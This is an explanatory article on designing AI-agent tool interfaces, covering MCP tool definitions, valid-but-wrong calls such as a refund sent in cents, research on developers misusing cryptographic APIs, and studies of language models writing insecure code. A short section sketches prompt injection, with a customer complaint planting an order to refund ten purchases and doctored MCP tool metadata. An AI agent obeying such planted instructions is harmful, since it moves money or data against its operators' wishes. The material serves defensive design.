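# Designing tool interfaces that AI agents are less likely to misuse

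## What is a tool interface, and what does it mean for an agent to misuse one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is an operation that the agent can call, such as searching a database, sending an email or deleting a file. Tools allow a model that could otherwise only produce text to change things in the world, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. Most of the agent's information about a tool comes from the tool interface, which consists of the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a list of parameters, and the results and error messages that each call returns. Work on designing these interfaces draws on recent experiments with agents and on much older research into why human programmers misuse interfaces written by other programmers.

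### One call from start to finish

Suppose that a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer paid $120 for two lamps and one arrived broken, so an employee types a request to refund $50 on payment `pay_8841`. The agent has a tool for this, which the shop's programmer defined as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_payment",
  "description": "Refunds a payment to the customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
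    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The payment to refund"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "The amount to refund"
      }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The schema, under `inputSchema`, is the machine-readable list of the tool's parameters. Here it requires text for `payment_id` and a number for `amount`. A schema can also restrict a parameter to a fixed set of values or give it a default value, which the tool uses when the caller leaves the parameter out.

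The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. It starts by sending the model the employee's request and the definitions of the available tools, all as text. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who use Claude, reproduces the template, which tells the model that it has access to a set of tools, then lists the definitions, then gives the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same arrangement. It adds that the definitions take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work from at once, and that developers pay for them like any other input, so long descriptions add to the cost of every request that includes them.

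The model answers with a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each parameter: `refund_payment`, with `pay_8841` as the payment and 50 as the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness extracts the name and values, runs the programmer's code with them, and sends the result to the model in a new request that also contains the conversation so far. The model then either makes another call or writes its final answer, and the harness repeats these steps until the model stops making calls. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, but the steps are the same. In the shop, the code returns a message that the refund succeeded, and the agent tells the employee that the customer's $50 is on its way.

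The model receives the tool's definition before a call and the result afterwards, but not the code behind the tool. It can't see anything else the code does, such as automatically emailing the customer or making a second payment if the same call arrives twice. A programmer unsure about `refund_payment` could read its code, but the model could do so only if somebody had also given it a tool for reading that file.

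An agent needs less explanation of a tool it has been trained to use. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with a handful of its own tool definitions, for jobs like running shell commands and editing files. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. The shop's refund tool was not part of any such training, so the agent has only the tool's three short descriptions to learn from.

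### The Model Context Protocol

One programmer wrote both the tool and the harness in this shop, but it is now common for an agent to use tools whose makers know nothing about it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that makes this practical. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a server as a program that offers tools and a host as an AI application that connects to one or more servers, so the host acts as the harness. The host sends each server a `tools/list` request and receives names, descriptions and schemas in return. It combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model, and when the model writes a call, the host passes it to the right server in a `tools/call` request. By July 2026 developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28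 to Claude* (2026), and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

The standard sets the format of a tool definition but leaves the content to the people who write the servers, whose choices vary. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. The field for the recipient was `to` in some and `recipient_id` in others, so a model that has used one `send_email` correctly may still call another incorrectly. Servers can also attach optional labels, called tool annotations, that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for instance, but the standard does not require them. The definition of `refund_payment` above would be a valid MCP tool.

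### Three kinds of faulty call

The definition still doesn't specify whether `amount` is in dollars or cents. Anthropic's guide to defining tools includes a close parallel, a good and a poor definition of a tool that looks up stock prices. The poor one has a single line, "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one has several sentences, including one that specifies the currency.

A model can't work out the unit of a refund amount from general knowledge of payment systems, because the systems differ. Stripe's *Create a refund* asks for a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so $50 is 5000. PayPal takes a decimal figure with a currency code, so "1.00" means one dollar. But a merchant who sends a PayPal refund through the payment company Verifone must use the smallest unit again, and in Verifone's *PayPal Refund*, 112 means $1.12. Workato's *Stripe Billing Operations* documents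 a real MCP tool named `refund_payment`, and its sample requests include a partial refund of $50. Stripe expects the amount in cents, so either the model or the tool's code must multiply by 100, and the model needs to know which one does.

In this example, the shop's code passes the number to Stripe unchanged, so the tool takes amounts in cents. Calls to it can go wrong in three ways, which *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) used to sort errors in an experiment on schemas. A call can be malformed ("interface misuse" in the paper), it can fail ("execution failure"), or it can be valid but wrong ("semantic misuse").

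A malformed call doesn't match the tool's schema. The model might leave out `payment_id`, or write "fifty dollars" where the schema requires a number. Software can catch these errors by checking the call against the schema before any money is transferred. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, requires servers to check their inputs. It has them report a bad value in the tool's result, flagged with `isError`, so that the model receives the explanation. Its sample error message rejects a departure date for being in the past and gives today's date. A model that reads this can correct the call and try again without human help. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* argued for the reporting rule on these grounds.

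A failed call fits the schema, but the tool cannot carry it out. For example, a colleague may have already refunded the lamp payment in full, or the agent may have requested more than the customer paid. Stripe returns an error in both cases. An ordinary, fixed schema could not have prevented either error, because the amount left to refund changes over time. The agent has wasted a step, but the error shows that the refund did not go through.

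The call in the shop was of the third kind, valid but wrong. It named a real payment and gave a number, so it satisfied the schema. The payment had $120 left on it, so the refund went through, and the customer got fifty cents. A result in Stripe's format would have shown an amount of 50, the currency, and the status "succeeded". That amount repeats the number the model sent, in the same ambiguous form, so even a careful reading of the result would tend to confirm the mistake.

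Whether the opposite mistake is caught depends partly on the size of the payment. If the tool had counted in dollars and the model had sent 5000, meaning cents, the request would have exceeded the $120 payment and returned an error. On a $9,000 payment, the same mistake would have sent the customer $5,000.

Valid but wrong calls are the most dangerous of the three because nothing reports an error, so nothing prompts the harness to stop or the model to try again. The model goes on to the next step as if the call had worked, and tells the employee that it did. The customer is probably the first person to notice. A checker that sees only the call is not much more likely to catch the mistake, because a fifty-cent refund could be right for another customer, and the call doesn't show what the employee wanted.

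A strong model might notice the gap in the description and first look up the payment to see whether the $120 appears as 120 or 12000. It would need a second tool to do that, and nothing in this interface prompts it to look. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models notice a false success. It gave twelve models from eight families ordinary tasks on live commercial data services, some of which return a success code even when they have not recognised part of the request. The models noticed the resulting failure in 12% of cases. The tasks were searches, not payments, so the figure may not carry over, but the difficulty is the same. The study also examined 721,320 parameters in public interface documents and found that 29.4% had no description at all, so `refund_payment`, with one vague line per parameter, is better documented than many existing interfaces.

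The harm from the third kind varies widely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a mild case as its opening example. The description of a stock-price tool called for either a period or "start and end", but the tool's author didn't list start and end as parameters or give a date format. When asked about events around one March, the model used the period instead and fetched several years of prices. The answers were slow and expensive, although no call failed. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, describes more harmful cases, in which agents picked the correct tool and made a successful call, but left a personnel task marked "draft" instead of "ready" or assigned a personnel case to the wrong employee.

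### Accidents and attacks

In all of these cases the user wanted something legitimate and the tool did what its maker built it to do. This separates accidental misuse from two other ways an agent can do damage with its tools. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a customer's complaint might contain a line ordering the agent to refund the last ten purchases. Attackers can also plant instructions in the tool definitions, and Li, Qiao and Gao cite several studies of attacks through doctored names, descriptions and other MCP metadata. The second is a harmful request from the user, such as when an employee has the agent send refunds to a friend.

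Both of these involve a person who wants the bad outcome and will look for a way around any safeguard. With an accident there is no such person. If the shop's programmer adds "in cents" to the description, nobody will look for a new way to make the agent confuse dollars with cents, so the change can be judged simply by how much less often the mistake occurs. Some precautions help against both deliberate and accidental misuse. The MCP specification advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before making the call, to prevent "malicious or accidental" data leaks.

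### Developers and agents

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one piece of software offers to another. Programmers who use APIs have been in a similar position to agents for decades, since they usually work from a written description of code that somebody else wrote. API misuse means using an API in a way that breaks its rules for correct or secure use, even if the resulting program runs. The fifty-cent refund would count as misuse whether an agent or a programmer had sent it.

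The companies that build the models rely on this resemblance. Anthropic tells engineers that they can treat tool use like any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model has. If not, the developer should find out what the person would ask and put the answers in the prompt. `refund_payment` fails this test because a sensible intern would first ask whether the amount is in dollars or cents. But the test is reliable only if descriptions that are clear to a person are also clear to a model, and those that trip up a person also trip up a model. That may well be true of a missing unit, but it is much less obvious for a badly chosen name, an unsafe default or a long page of warnings, all of which can mislead people because of human memory, habit and impatience.

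A developer can also check the code they write from the documentation before using it on a real account. A colleague can review it, and the developer can run it on a Stripe test account and see that it refunds fifty cents instead of fifty dollars. Once the code is right, it sends the right amount every time. An agent reads the description and immediately acts on the real account. It also writes a new call each time, so one correct refund doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

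For an agent, the nearest thing to code review is a person who approves each call, and the MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call. That person would see a request to refund payment `pay_8841`, amount 50, which would look right to an employee who had just asked for $50.

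## Why do developers misuse security-critical APIs?

Programmers, like the shop's agent, write calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing. Researchers have studied these mistakes most closely in cryptography, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most programmers use a ready-made library for this because designing a cipher requires a specialist. Experts largely agree on how to use such a library safely, so researchers can check a program against known rules. A program that breaks the rules usually works well otherwise. It scrambles and unscrambles the data, so the programmer has no reason to suspect a problem.

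### How common misuse is

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that checks Android apps against six rules for using cryptography. One rule forbids building a fixed encryption key into an app, where anyone who downloads the app can find it. The researchers collected 145,095 apps from Google's app store in 2012 and completed the check on 11,748 that used cryptography. Of these, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

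*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) traced 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities to their causes, using a public database and covering January 2011 to May 2014. It found that 223 of them (83%) were in applications that used cryptographic libraries, and only 17% were in the libraries themselves.

The paper describes all 223 as misuses of libraries, which is a loose use of the word. In 79 of them, the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data with no encryption, so there was no call to get wrong. The other 144 are misuse in the strict sense and make up a little over half of the 269 flaws. The largest group of these, 42 flaws, came from applications that did not properly check the certificate a server uses to prove its identity. Another 35 used an outdated cipher, and 25 had a key written into the code.

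### One misuse in full: ECB mode

The rule that Android developers broke most often forbids encrypting data in electronic codebook (ECB) mode. The standard cipher AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, roughly 16 characters of English text, so anything longer has to be cut into blocks. A mode is a method for handling those blocks. ECB, the simplest mode, encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks.

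If a clinic's app encrypts each patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", in ECB mode with one key, every "negative" becomes the same meaningless string and every "positive" becomes another. A thief who copies the file can't decrypt anything, but can see that it contains only two values and that one is rare. A patient who sees the file and knows her own result can work out everyone else's by comparing their strings with hers.

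Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by mixing each block with the encrypted block before it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program mixes it with a random value called an initialization vector. If that value is new each time, two "negatives" no longer look alike once encrypted.

In Java, the language of most Android apps at the time, a programmer chooses the cipher and the mode with a piece of text:

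```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES")
Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding")
```

The second line specifies CBC. The first specifies no mode, so on Android it defaulted to ECB. Egele and colleagues found 5,656 apps that used ECB because the programmer had specified only a cipher, and 2,000 that specified ECB explicitly. The official documentation explained that programmers could specify a mode but didn't give the default. To find it, they had to experiment, search the web or read the library's source code.

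These numbers suggest that the default is the main cause, though we can't tell from them how many of the 5,656 would have picked a safe mode if the library had required a choice. The short line of code still selected ECB in March 2023, the end of the period covered by *From Struggle to Simplicity with a Usable and Secure API for Encryption* (Firouzi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2024). That study examined 400 posts about Java encryption on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 127 of them either used ECB or named no mode.

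### Interfaces too low-level for the task

A clinic programmer who wants to keep test results private has to choose a cipher, a mode, an initialization vector and a padding scheme to use the Java interface. *I Do and I Understand. Not Yet True for Security APIs* (Lo Iacono and Gorski, 2017) distinguishes interfaces that offer such building blocks from those that offer a complete task, such as a user login or a secure file transfer. The building blocks can be combined in many more ways, but only an expert can be trusted to combine them well.

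Even developers who care about security and keep working on it can misuse these APIs repeatedly. In the Android study, Egele and colleagues followed two years of changes to one such developer's open-source password manager. The developer began with ECB and put two random bytes in front of each password, which disguised only the first block. The developer then switched to CBC but hard-coded the initialization vector. Later versions used a random vector, but generated it with Java's ordinary random number generator, whose output is too predictable for cryptography.

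Nadi, Krüger and colleagues (2016), in *Jumping Through Hoops*, studied what Java developers find hard about cryptography. They read the 100 most-viewed Stack Overflow questions on the subject, examined 100 code repositories, and surveyed 48 developers. In 53 of the 93 relevant questions (57%), the person had some knowledge of the subject but could not work out how to use the API. One person discarded the output of a method that encrypts part of the data, so the message could not be decrypted correctly. Lack of knowledge was the main obstacle in only 14 cases, including three people who had confused encryption with hashing, which is irreversible by design. The surveyed developers felt fairly confident about choosing the right concept, but they found the APIs too low-level and wanted ones built around tasks.

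The 57% is a rough figure because the two researchers who independently sorted the questions agreed only moderately about the obstacles (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). People tend to ask for help when something visibly fails, and a programmer whose code used ECB without their knowledge would have had no reason to ask. The study is therefore better evidence of why developers get stuck than of why they make mistakes they never notice.

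### Five libraries compared

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a better interface prevents those unnoticed mistakes. The study recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and assigned each person one of five libraries and a few short tasks. Some participants did symmetric tasks, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts, while others did asymmetric tasks, which use a public key and a private key and included checking a certificate. The instructions described an app for people gathering evidence in dangerous places, whose devices might be seized and hacked, so all participants knew that security mattered.

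Three of the five libraries (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) were designed to make cryptography easy, a goal not claimed for PyCrypto or M2Crypto. Two reviewers judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. The table gives the results for symmetric tasks as odds relative to PyCrypto, the most popular of the five. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 19 times as high do not mean that success was 19 times as likely.

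| Library | Designed to be easy? | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 (could be chance) |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (could be chance) | 19 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (could be chance) | 11 |

Programmers wrote much more secure code with the simplified libraries, largely because these left them fewer decisions to make. Of the 41 people who did the symmetric tasks with PyCrypto, 23 encrypted in ECB mode and 29 used a fixed initialization vector. Nobody made either mistake in the same task with any of the three simplified libraries.

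The clearest evidence for simplicity comes from one library, cryptography.io. It has a high-level layer called "recipes", which makes the delicate choices for the programmer, and a low-level layer called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials, which leaves those choices to the programmer. Participants could do most of the symmetric tasks with recipes, but the asymmetric ones mostly required hazmat. The odds of secure code were 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto on the symmetric tasks, but only about one and a half times as high on the asymmetric ones. Differences between the tasks could also have caused this drop, but with the other libraries the asymmetric code was, if anything, more secure than the symmetric code.

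Keyczar shows that a simple interface can still fail. Of the 23 working solutions that used it, 18 were secure, but only 13.7% of the asymmetric tasks with Keyczar ended in working code, compared with 89.5% of the symmetric tasks with cryptography.io. Keyczar's documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and developers had to generate keys from the command line instead of in their program. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Developers who give up on Keyczar may well turn to PyCrypto, which participants preferred even though they used it less safely.

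Missing features also led developers to write insecure code. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, so 17 of its users invented their own insecure method during the symmetric tasks.

Code examples had a strong effect, which could be good or bad. Pasting in code roughly tripled the odds that a solution worked. But when participants had to choose a cipher to protect a stored key, 11 PyCrypto users chose DES, an old cipher that is now easy to break, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers containing insecure code as sources. M2Crypto users had the same choice and no examples in the official documentation, yet none of them picked a weak cipher. The first search results for M2Crypto happened to use AES.

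Developers also made mistakes when the documentation included a good example. The cryptography.io documentation showed a random salt, an extra value that makes passwords harder to guess in bulk, but didn't explain why it had to be random. Ten people used a fixed salt instead.

In 78 of 396 tasks (19.7%), participants believed their code was secure when it was not. The rate did not differ reliably between libraries. Years of Python experience had no measurable effect on how secure the code was, and a background in security helped only slightly, a difference that could have been chance.

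The study compared whole libraries, so it can't fully separate the effect of an interface from that of its documentation. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 1,315 of the 1,571 who agreed to take part are missing from the final results. More people dropped out with Keyczar and M2Crypto than with PyCrypto, and those who finished may have been more skilled, which would make those two libraries look better than they are.

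### Security that nobody asked for

All of these participants knew they were supposed to write secure code. In ordinary work, a client asks for a working login page and may never mention how to store the passwords. The safe method is to store only a salted hash of each password, a scrambled value that can't be reversed, so a thief who copies the database still has to guess the passwords. But users can log in just as easily if the site stores their passwords as plain text.

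*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2017) began a series of experiments at the University of Bonn on why developers misuse security-critical APIs. The researchers asked computer science students to program the registration page of a university social network. They told half the students that the study was about API usability, and explicitly told the other half to store the passwords securely. Forty students took part, including those in a later extension of the study. Two of the 20 students without the security instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who received it.

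A well-designed function doesn't help programmers who never think of calling it. Half of the students worked with Spring, a programming framework with built-in secure password storage that developers have to switch on. Only two of the uninstructed students tried to store passwords securely, so most of those using Spring must have left the feature off.

Students might take more care over a paid job, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave a similar task to freelance developers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, a news feature about the research, reports that many of the freelancers also left out secure storage unless asked for it. Some left it out even when asked, and others used methods well below the accepted standard.

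The 79 flaws in which applications had not encrypted sensitive data at all fit the same explanation, although a database entry doesn't record what the programmer was thinking. These applications never called an encryption function, so improving its parameters would not have prevented the flaws.

### Green and Smith's ten principles

In 2016 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the usable-security researcher Matthew Smith argued in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* that designers of security APIs should stop expecting their users to be experts. They proposed ten principles, which the German university H-BRS summarises in its guideline *Usable Crypto APIs*. The table groups the principles by the part of the interface they mainly concern, which the original list does not do.

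| Part of the interface | Principles |
|---|---|
| Naming and familiar form | Follow the conventions developers already know. Make code that uses the API easy to read and update. |
| Defaults | Make defaults safe and never ambiguous. Build cryptography into ordinary APIs, so that most developers never have to call a cryptographic one. |
| Documentation | Make the API easy to learn without expertise in cryptography. Make it easy to use even without documentation. |
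| Resistance to misuse | Make the API hard to misuse, with visible errors when somebody does. Make it powerful enough for both security and other needs. Provide a testing mode. Help with what the end user sees when something goes wrong. |

None of the ten is about names alone, although a misleading parameter can do great damage, as when programmers weakened a security check in the networking library cURL by setting its parameter to "true". The testing mode can help prevent misuse because developers often need to run their software with weaker security while they test it. If the API offers no proper way to do that, they may switch off a check in the code and forget to restore it.

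Code should be easy to update because good choices go out of date. The Android study recommended CBC with a random initialization vector. A decade later, Firouzi and colleagues listed CBC among the pitfalls that Tink, a newer encryption library from Google, helps developers avoid. Developers who had followed the earlier advice by naming CBC in their app's code would need to edit it, but a library that chooses the mode itself can switch to a better one for new data.

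The experiments support some of these principles better than others. ECB on Android is a strong case against unsafe defaults, and the five-library comparison supports limiting developers' opportunities to choose wrongly. Naiakshina's study of students supports building security into ordinary functions, because if the registration feature had hashed passwords automatically, nobody would have had to remember to ask for it. But no library in the comparison came close to being usable without documentation. Keyczar had the simplest interface, and poor documentation was one of the main reasons people couldn't use it.

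Visible errors also have to point to the right problem. Firouzi and colleagues found 61 posts in which Java had reported bad padding, meaning a fault in how the program filled the last block. Padding was the cause in only 19. The others had mistakes such as a wrong key or a mismatched text encoding, so the message misled developers about what to fix. Tink spares developers many of the choices that lead to such errors, but its message for a failed decryption doesn't indicate that the keys differ.

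Much of the advice in this field has never been tested. In *Don't forget your classics* (2021), Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues collected 883 recommendations from 65 papers on API design, software engineering and security, published over 45 years. Researchers had empirically tested fewer than a quarter of them, and an even smaller share of those for security APIs. Green and Smith drew on other designers' earlier lists, and some of the ideas in those lists go back to a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Long use suggests that practitioners find the principles helpful, but it doesn't show how many mistakes each one prevents.

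### How many misuses matter?

One could object to a figure like 88% on the grounds that many of these mistakes hurt nobody. The Android study used static analysis, which inspects code without running it. This can detect an outdated function, but usually not what the function is being used for. For example, MD5 is a hash function that nobody should use to protect passwords, but it is harmless for checking whether a file has changed by accident.

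Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, tested the objection on 936 open-source Java projects, most of them developed or guided by companies. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 (again 88%) contained at least one reported misuse. The researchers examined 157 of the 2,695 reports by hand. They could not make sense of 31 and judged roughly three quarters of the rest to be correct, meaning that the code did break a rule.

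Many of those correct reports still gave a developer nothing useful to do. Nine concerned code with no security purpose, such as an MD5 check for changes to an array. Another 22 were about secrets kept in Java strings, which stay in memory longer than they should, although some other APIs supply the secret only as a string. Thirteen reports in the sample came from mistakes that programmers had written deliberately to test their own security tools.

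The researchers also reported 55 misuses to the projects' maintainers and heard back about 22. The maintainers had fixed one and dismissed 15, saying, for example, that the code only generated test data or never reached customers.

The 15 dismissals out of 22 suggest that the raw count of misuses overstates the danger, but maintainers can be wrong about whether code is safe. In the Python experiment, a fifth of the solutions came from people who wrongly believed their code was secure. Wickert and colleagues rated 43% of the reported misuses as highly severe, including predictable keys and connections that an attacker could intercept. Like the raw count, however, that figure doesn't account for how the code is used, because they assigned severity by the type of mistake. An insecure hash function ranks as highly severe whether it protects passwords or compares files.

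Analysers also miss real misuses. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2024) ran several of them on collections of Java code with known mistakes. CryptoGuard missed 24 of 144 misuses in one collection and 40 of 477 in another. It recognised the weak cipher DES when it was written "DES" but not "des", although Java accepts both. So the raw rates contain errors in both directions, and nobody has measured how far they cancel out.

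Some of the misuses in the Android study were dangerous. Egele and colleagues extracted the fixed key from a game with at least 50 million installations and used it to decrypt the game's network traffic. They could also recover the Google passwords that a bookmark manager had stored on its users' phones. But an app counts towards the 88% if it breaks a single rule, even if it exposes only trivial data, so the percentage is a poor estimate of how many apps put their users at risk.

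The objection applies much less to the Python experiment, where human reviewers judged the code and every task involved something that needed protection. In the hardest task, checking a server's certificate, 22.4% of participants produced code that worked, but none of that code was secure.

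## Do language models misuse the same APIs when they write code?

A language model that writes code does the same job as the developers in these studies, often with the same libraries. If it makes the same mistakes for the same reasons, the remedies that work for developers may also work for agents. But each cause of misuse in developers can affect a model only if the model meets certain conditions.

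Developers copy insecure code from websites. A language model doesn't need to, but it may still reproduce insecure code because it learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of public code, much of it insecure. This would happen if insecure patterns were common in its training data, or in the files it reads during a task, and later training hadn't taught it to avoid them. Such a model would make the mistakes that are most common in public code, and would write less secure code if somebody put a flaw in a neighbouring file.

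Developers who are asked only for a working login page often don't think about how it stores passwords. A model would overlook this too if it treated the request as a complete list of what the user wants. The model might still be capable of writing secure code. If so, a one-sentence reminder should improve its code, and it should often find the flaw when asked to check.

Developers who can't tell a safe option from an unsafe one go wrong when an API gives them too many choices. A model has probably read about all the options, but it still has to get every choice right. If it gets each of five independent choices right 90% of the time, it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). So misuse should be more common in tasks with many security decisions, and rarer where the library handles those decisions.

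Missing documentation should matter little for a library that many public programs use, because the model has effectively memorised how to call it. The model has to guess how to call a rare or recently changed library, so it will probably sometimes call functions that no longer exist or never did.

Developers may also stop work as soon as the code runs. A model's effort is limited by how much text it writes before it answers. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and users can often adjust its length. If limited effort causes misuse in models, more reasoning should reduce it.

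### Misuse in generated Java code

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, on 48 programming tasks that did not ask for secure coding, and collected 30 answers to each. Of the answers, 946 compiled and used the right API, but about 70% of these programs misused it. For roughly half of the tasks, every one of these programs misused the API.

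The researchers found 20 types of misuse, all of them already common in software written by people. For example, most of the programs for ordinary encryption used ECB mode. Among programs that used Java's main cryptography library, 62% contained a misuse. An earlier study of open-source Java projects found misuse in 64% of their uses of the same library. We would expect this overlap if models reproduce the code they learned from. The two percentages could also be close by coincidence, because one counts short programs for selected tasks and the other counts uses of the library in whole projects.

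Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, repeated part of this test with two newer models, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off) and Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 12 security functions from the earlier study, nine for cryptography and three for secure connections, and wrote a task for each in three different wordings. Each model answered each wording 30 times under each of 11 conditions, which produced 23,760 programs. The researchers checked the valid programs, meaning those that compiled and used the required API, for 13 known types of misuse, both with an automatic analyser and by hand.

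When the models received only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained a misuse. In another condition, the researchers added a general instruction to write secure, modern code. In the rest, they added passages from a collection of 2,954 passages that included official documentation, developer guides, code examples and 13 short descriptions of misuse. A search program usually picked the five that best matched the task. The table shows the share of valid programs with a misuse.

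| Added to the task | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages from the whole collection, found by keyword | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages from the whole collection, found by meaning (three search programs) | 5.6% to 14.2% | 25.8% to 29.5% |
| Passages picked by a researcher | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| API documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
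| Developer guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of misuse only | 0% | 29.5% |

The general instruction halved misuse by GPT-5.5 but made little difference to Llama. API documentation was the least helpful of the four single sources, perhaps because it explains how to call a function but often not which option is safe. The ranking of the sources is uncertain because the study covered only 12 functions. When the same program searched the whole collection for comparison, only GPT-5.5's zero was clearly not due to chance.

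None of GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs contained a known misuse, but the 13 descriptions it was given came from the same list that the researchers used to judge the programs. Each description named a mistake, explained the danger and gave a rule for avoiding it, so the model was told in advance what it would be judged on. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can follow such rules, but it doesn't show whether the model avoids mistakes that aren't on the list. Llama misused the API in 29.5% of its valid programs even with the descriptions. A slightly smaller share of GPT-5.5's programs were valid with the descriptions (94.1%) than with code examples (100%), but it still produced more programs that were both valid and free of known misuse than in any other condition.

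This weakness matters less for designing a tool than for securing a whole application, because the tool's designer often knows which mistakes callers make and can list them.

Misuse was concentrated in certain tasks. Neither model misused the API for digital signatures, where the main mistake on the list is using a key that is too short. Both often failed at turning a password into an encryption key, which requires a random salt, enough rounds of hashing and a password that isn't written into the code. This fits the prediction about choices, but the number of choices can't be the whole explanation. All of Llama's valid programs for opening a secure connection were faulty, and the typical mistake there is omitting one check, which confirms that the server's name matches its certificate.

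### Copied code and unstated goals

Few researchers can change a model's training data and retrain it, so it is hard to test whether the model's mistakes come from that data. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, changed the code around the task instead. They built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required an agent to write the same missing code, which needed a safeguard such as a check that incoming data fits in the memory set aside for it. Similar code elsewhere in the project included that safeguard in only one of the two versions.

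The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, and GLM 5.3 at maximum effort. All five wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five but didn't eliminate it for any of them.

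These were memory errors, not misused security APIs, but the task was identical in both versions, so the experiment is strong evidence that models copy insecure code from their surroundings. They also copy secure code. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need to consult. Compared with having no finished applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the rate of working, secure code by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

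The agents could usually recognise their own mistakes. Three were asked to review the flawed C and C++ code they had just written, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In *Broken by Default* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B likewise detected 70 of 89 vulnerabilities on review.

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same unused knowledge in five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the models' internal activity on pairs of programs that differed in one cryptographic choice, and extracted a pattern that was stronger for the secure programs. When they strengthened this pattern while the models wrote new code, without adding anything to the prompt, the rate of secure choices rose by 5 to 15 percentage points.

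If models often know better, a reminder should help, as it did with the students who stored passwords. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions specified what the software had to do but didn't mention security. Six agents worked at their highest reasoning effort: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. They produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 16% to 25%. The researchers favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so these figures don't show how often ordinary generated code is insecure.

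They then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but by only 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An explicit security prompt improved the older models in *Broken by Default* by 4 points on average. Newer models may therefore respond better to security reminders, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not.

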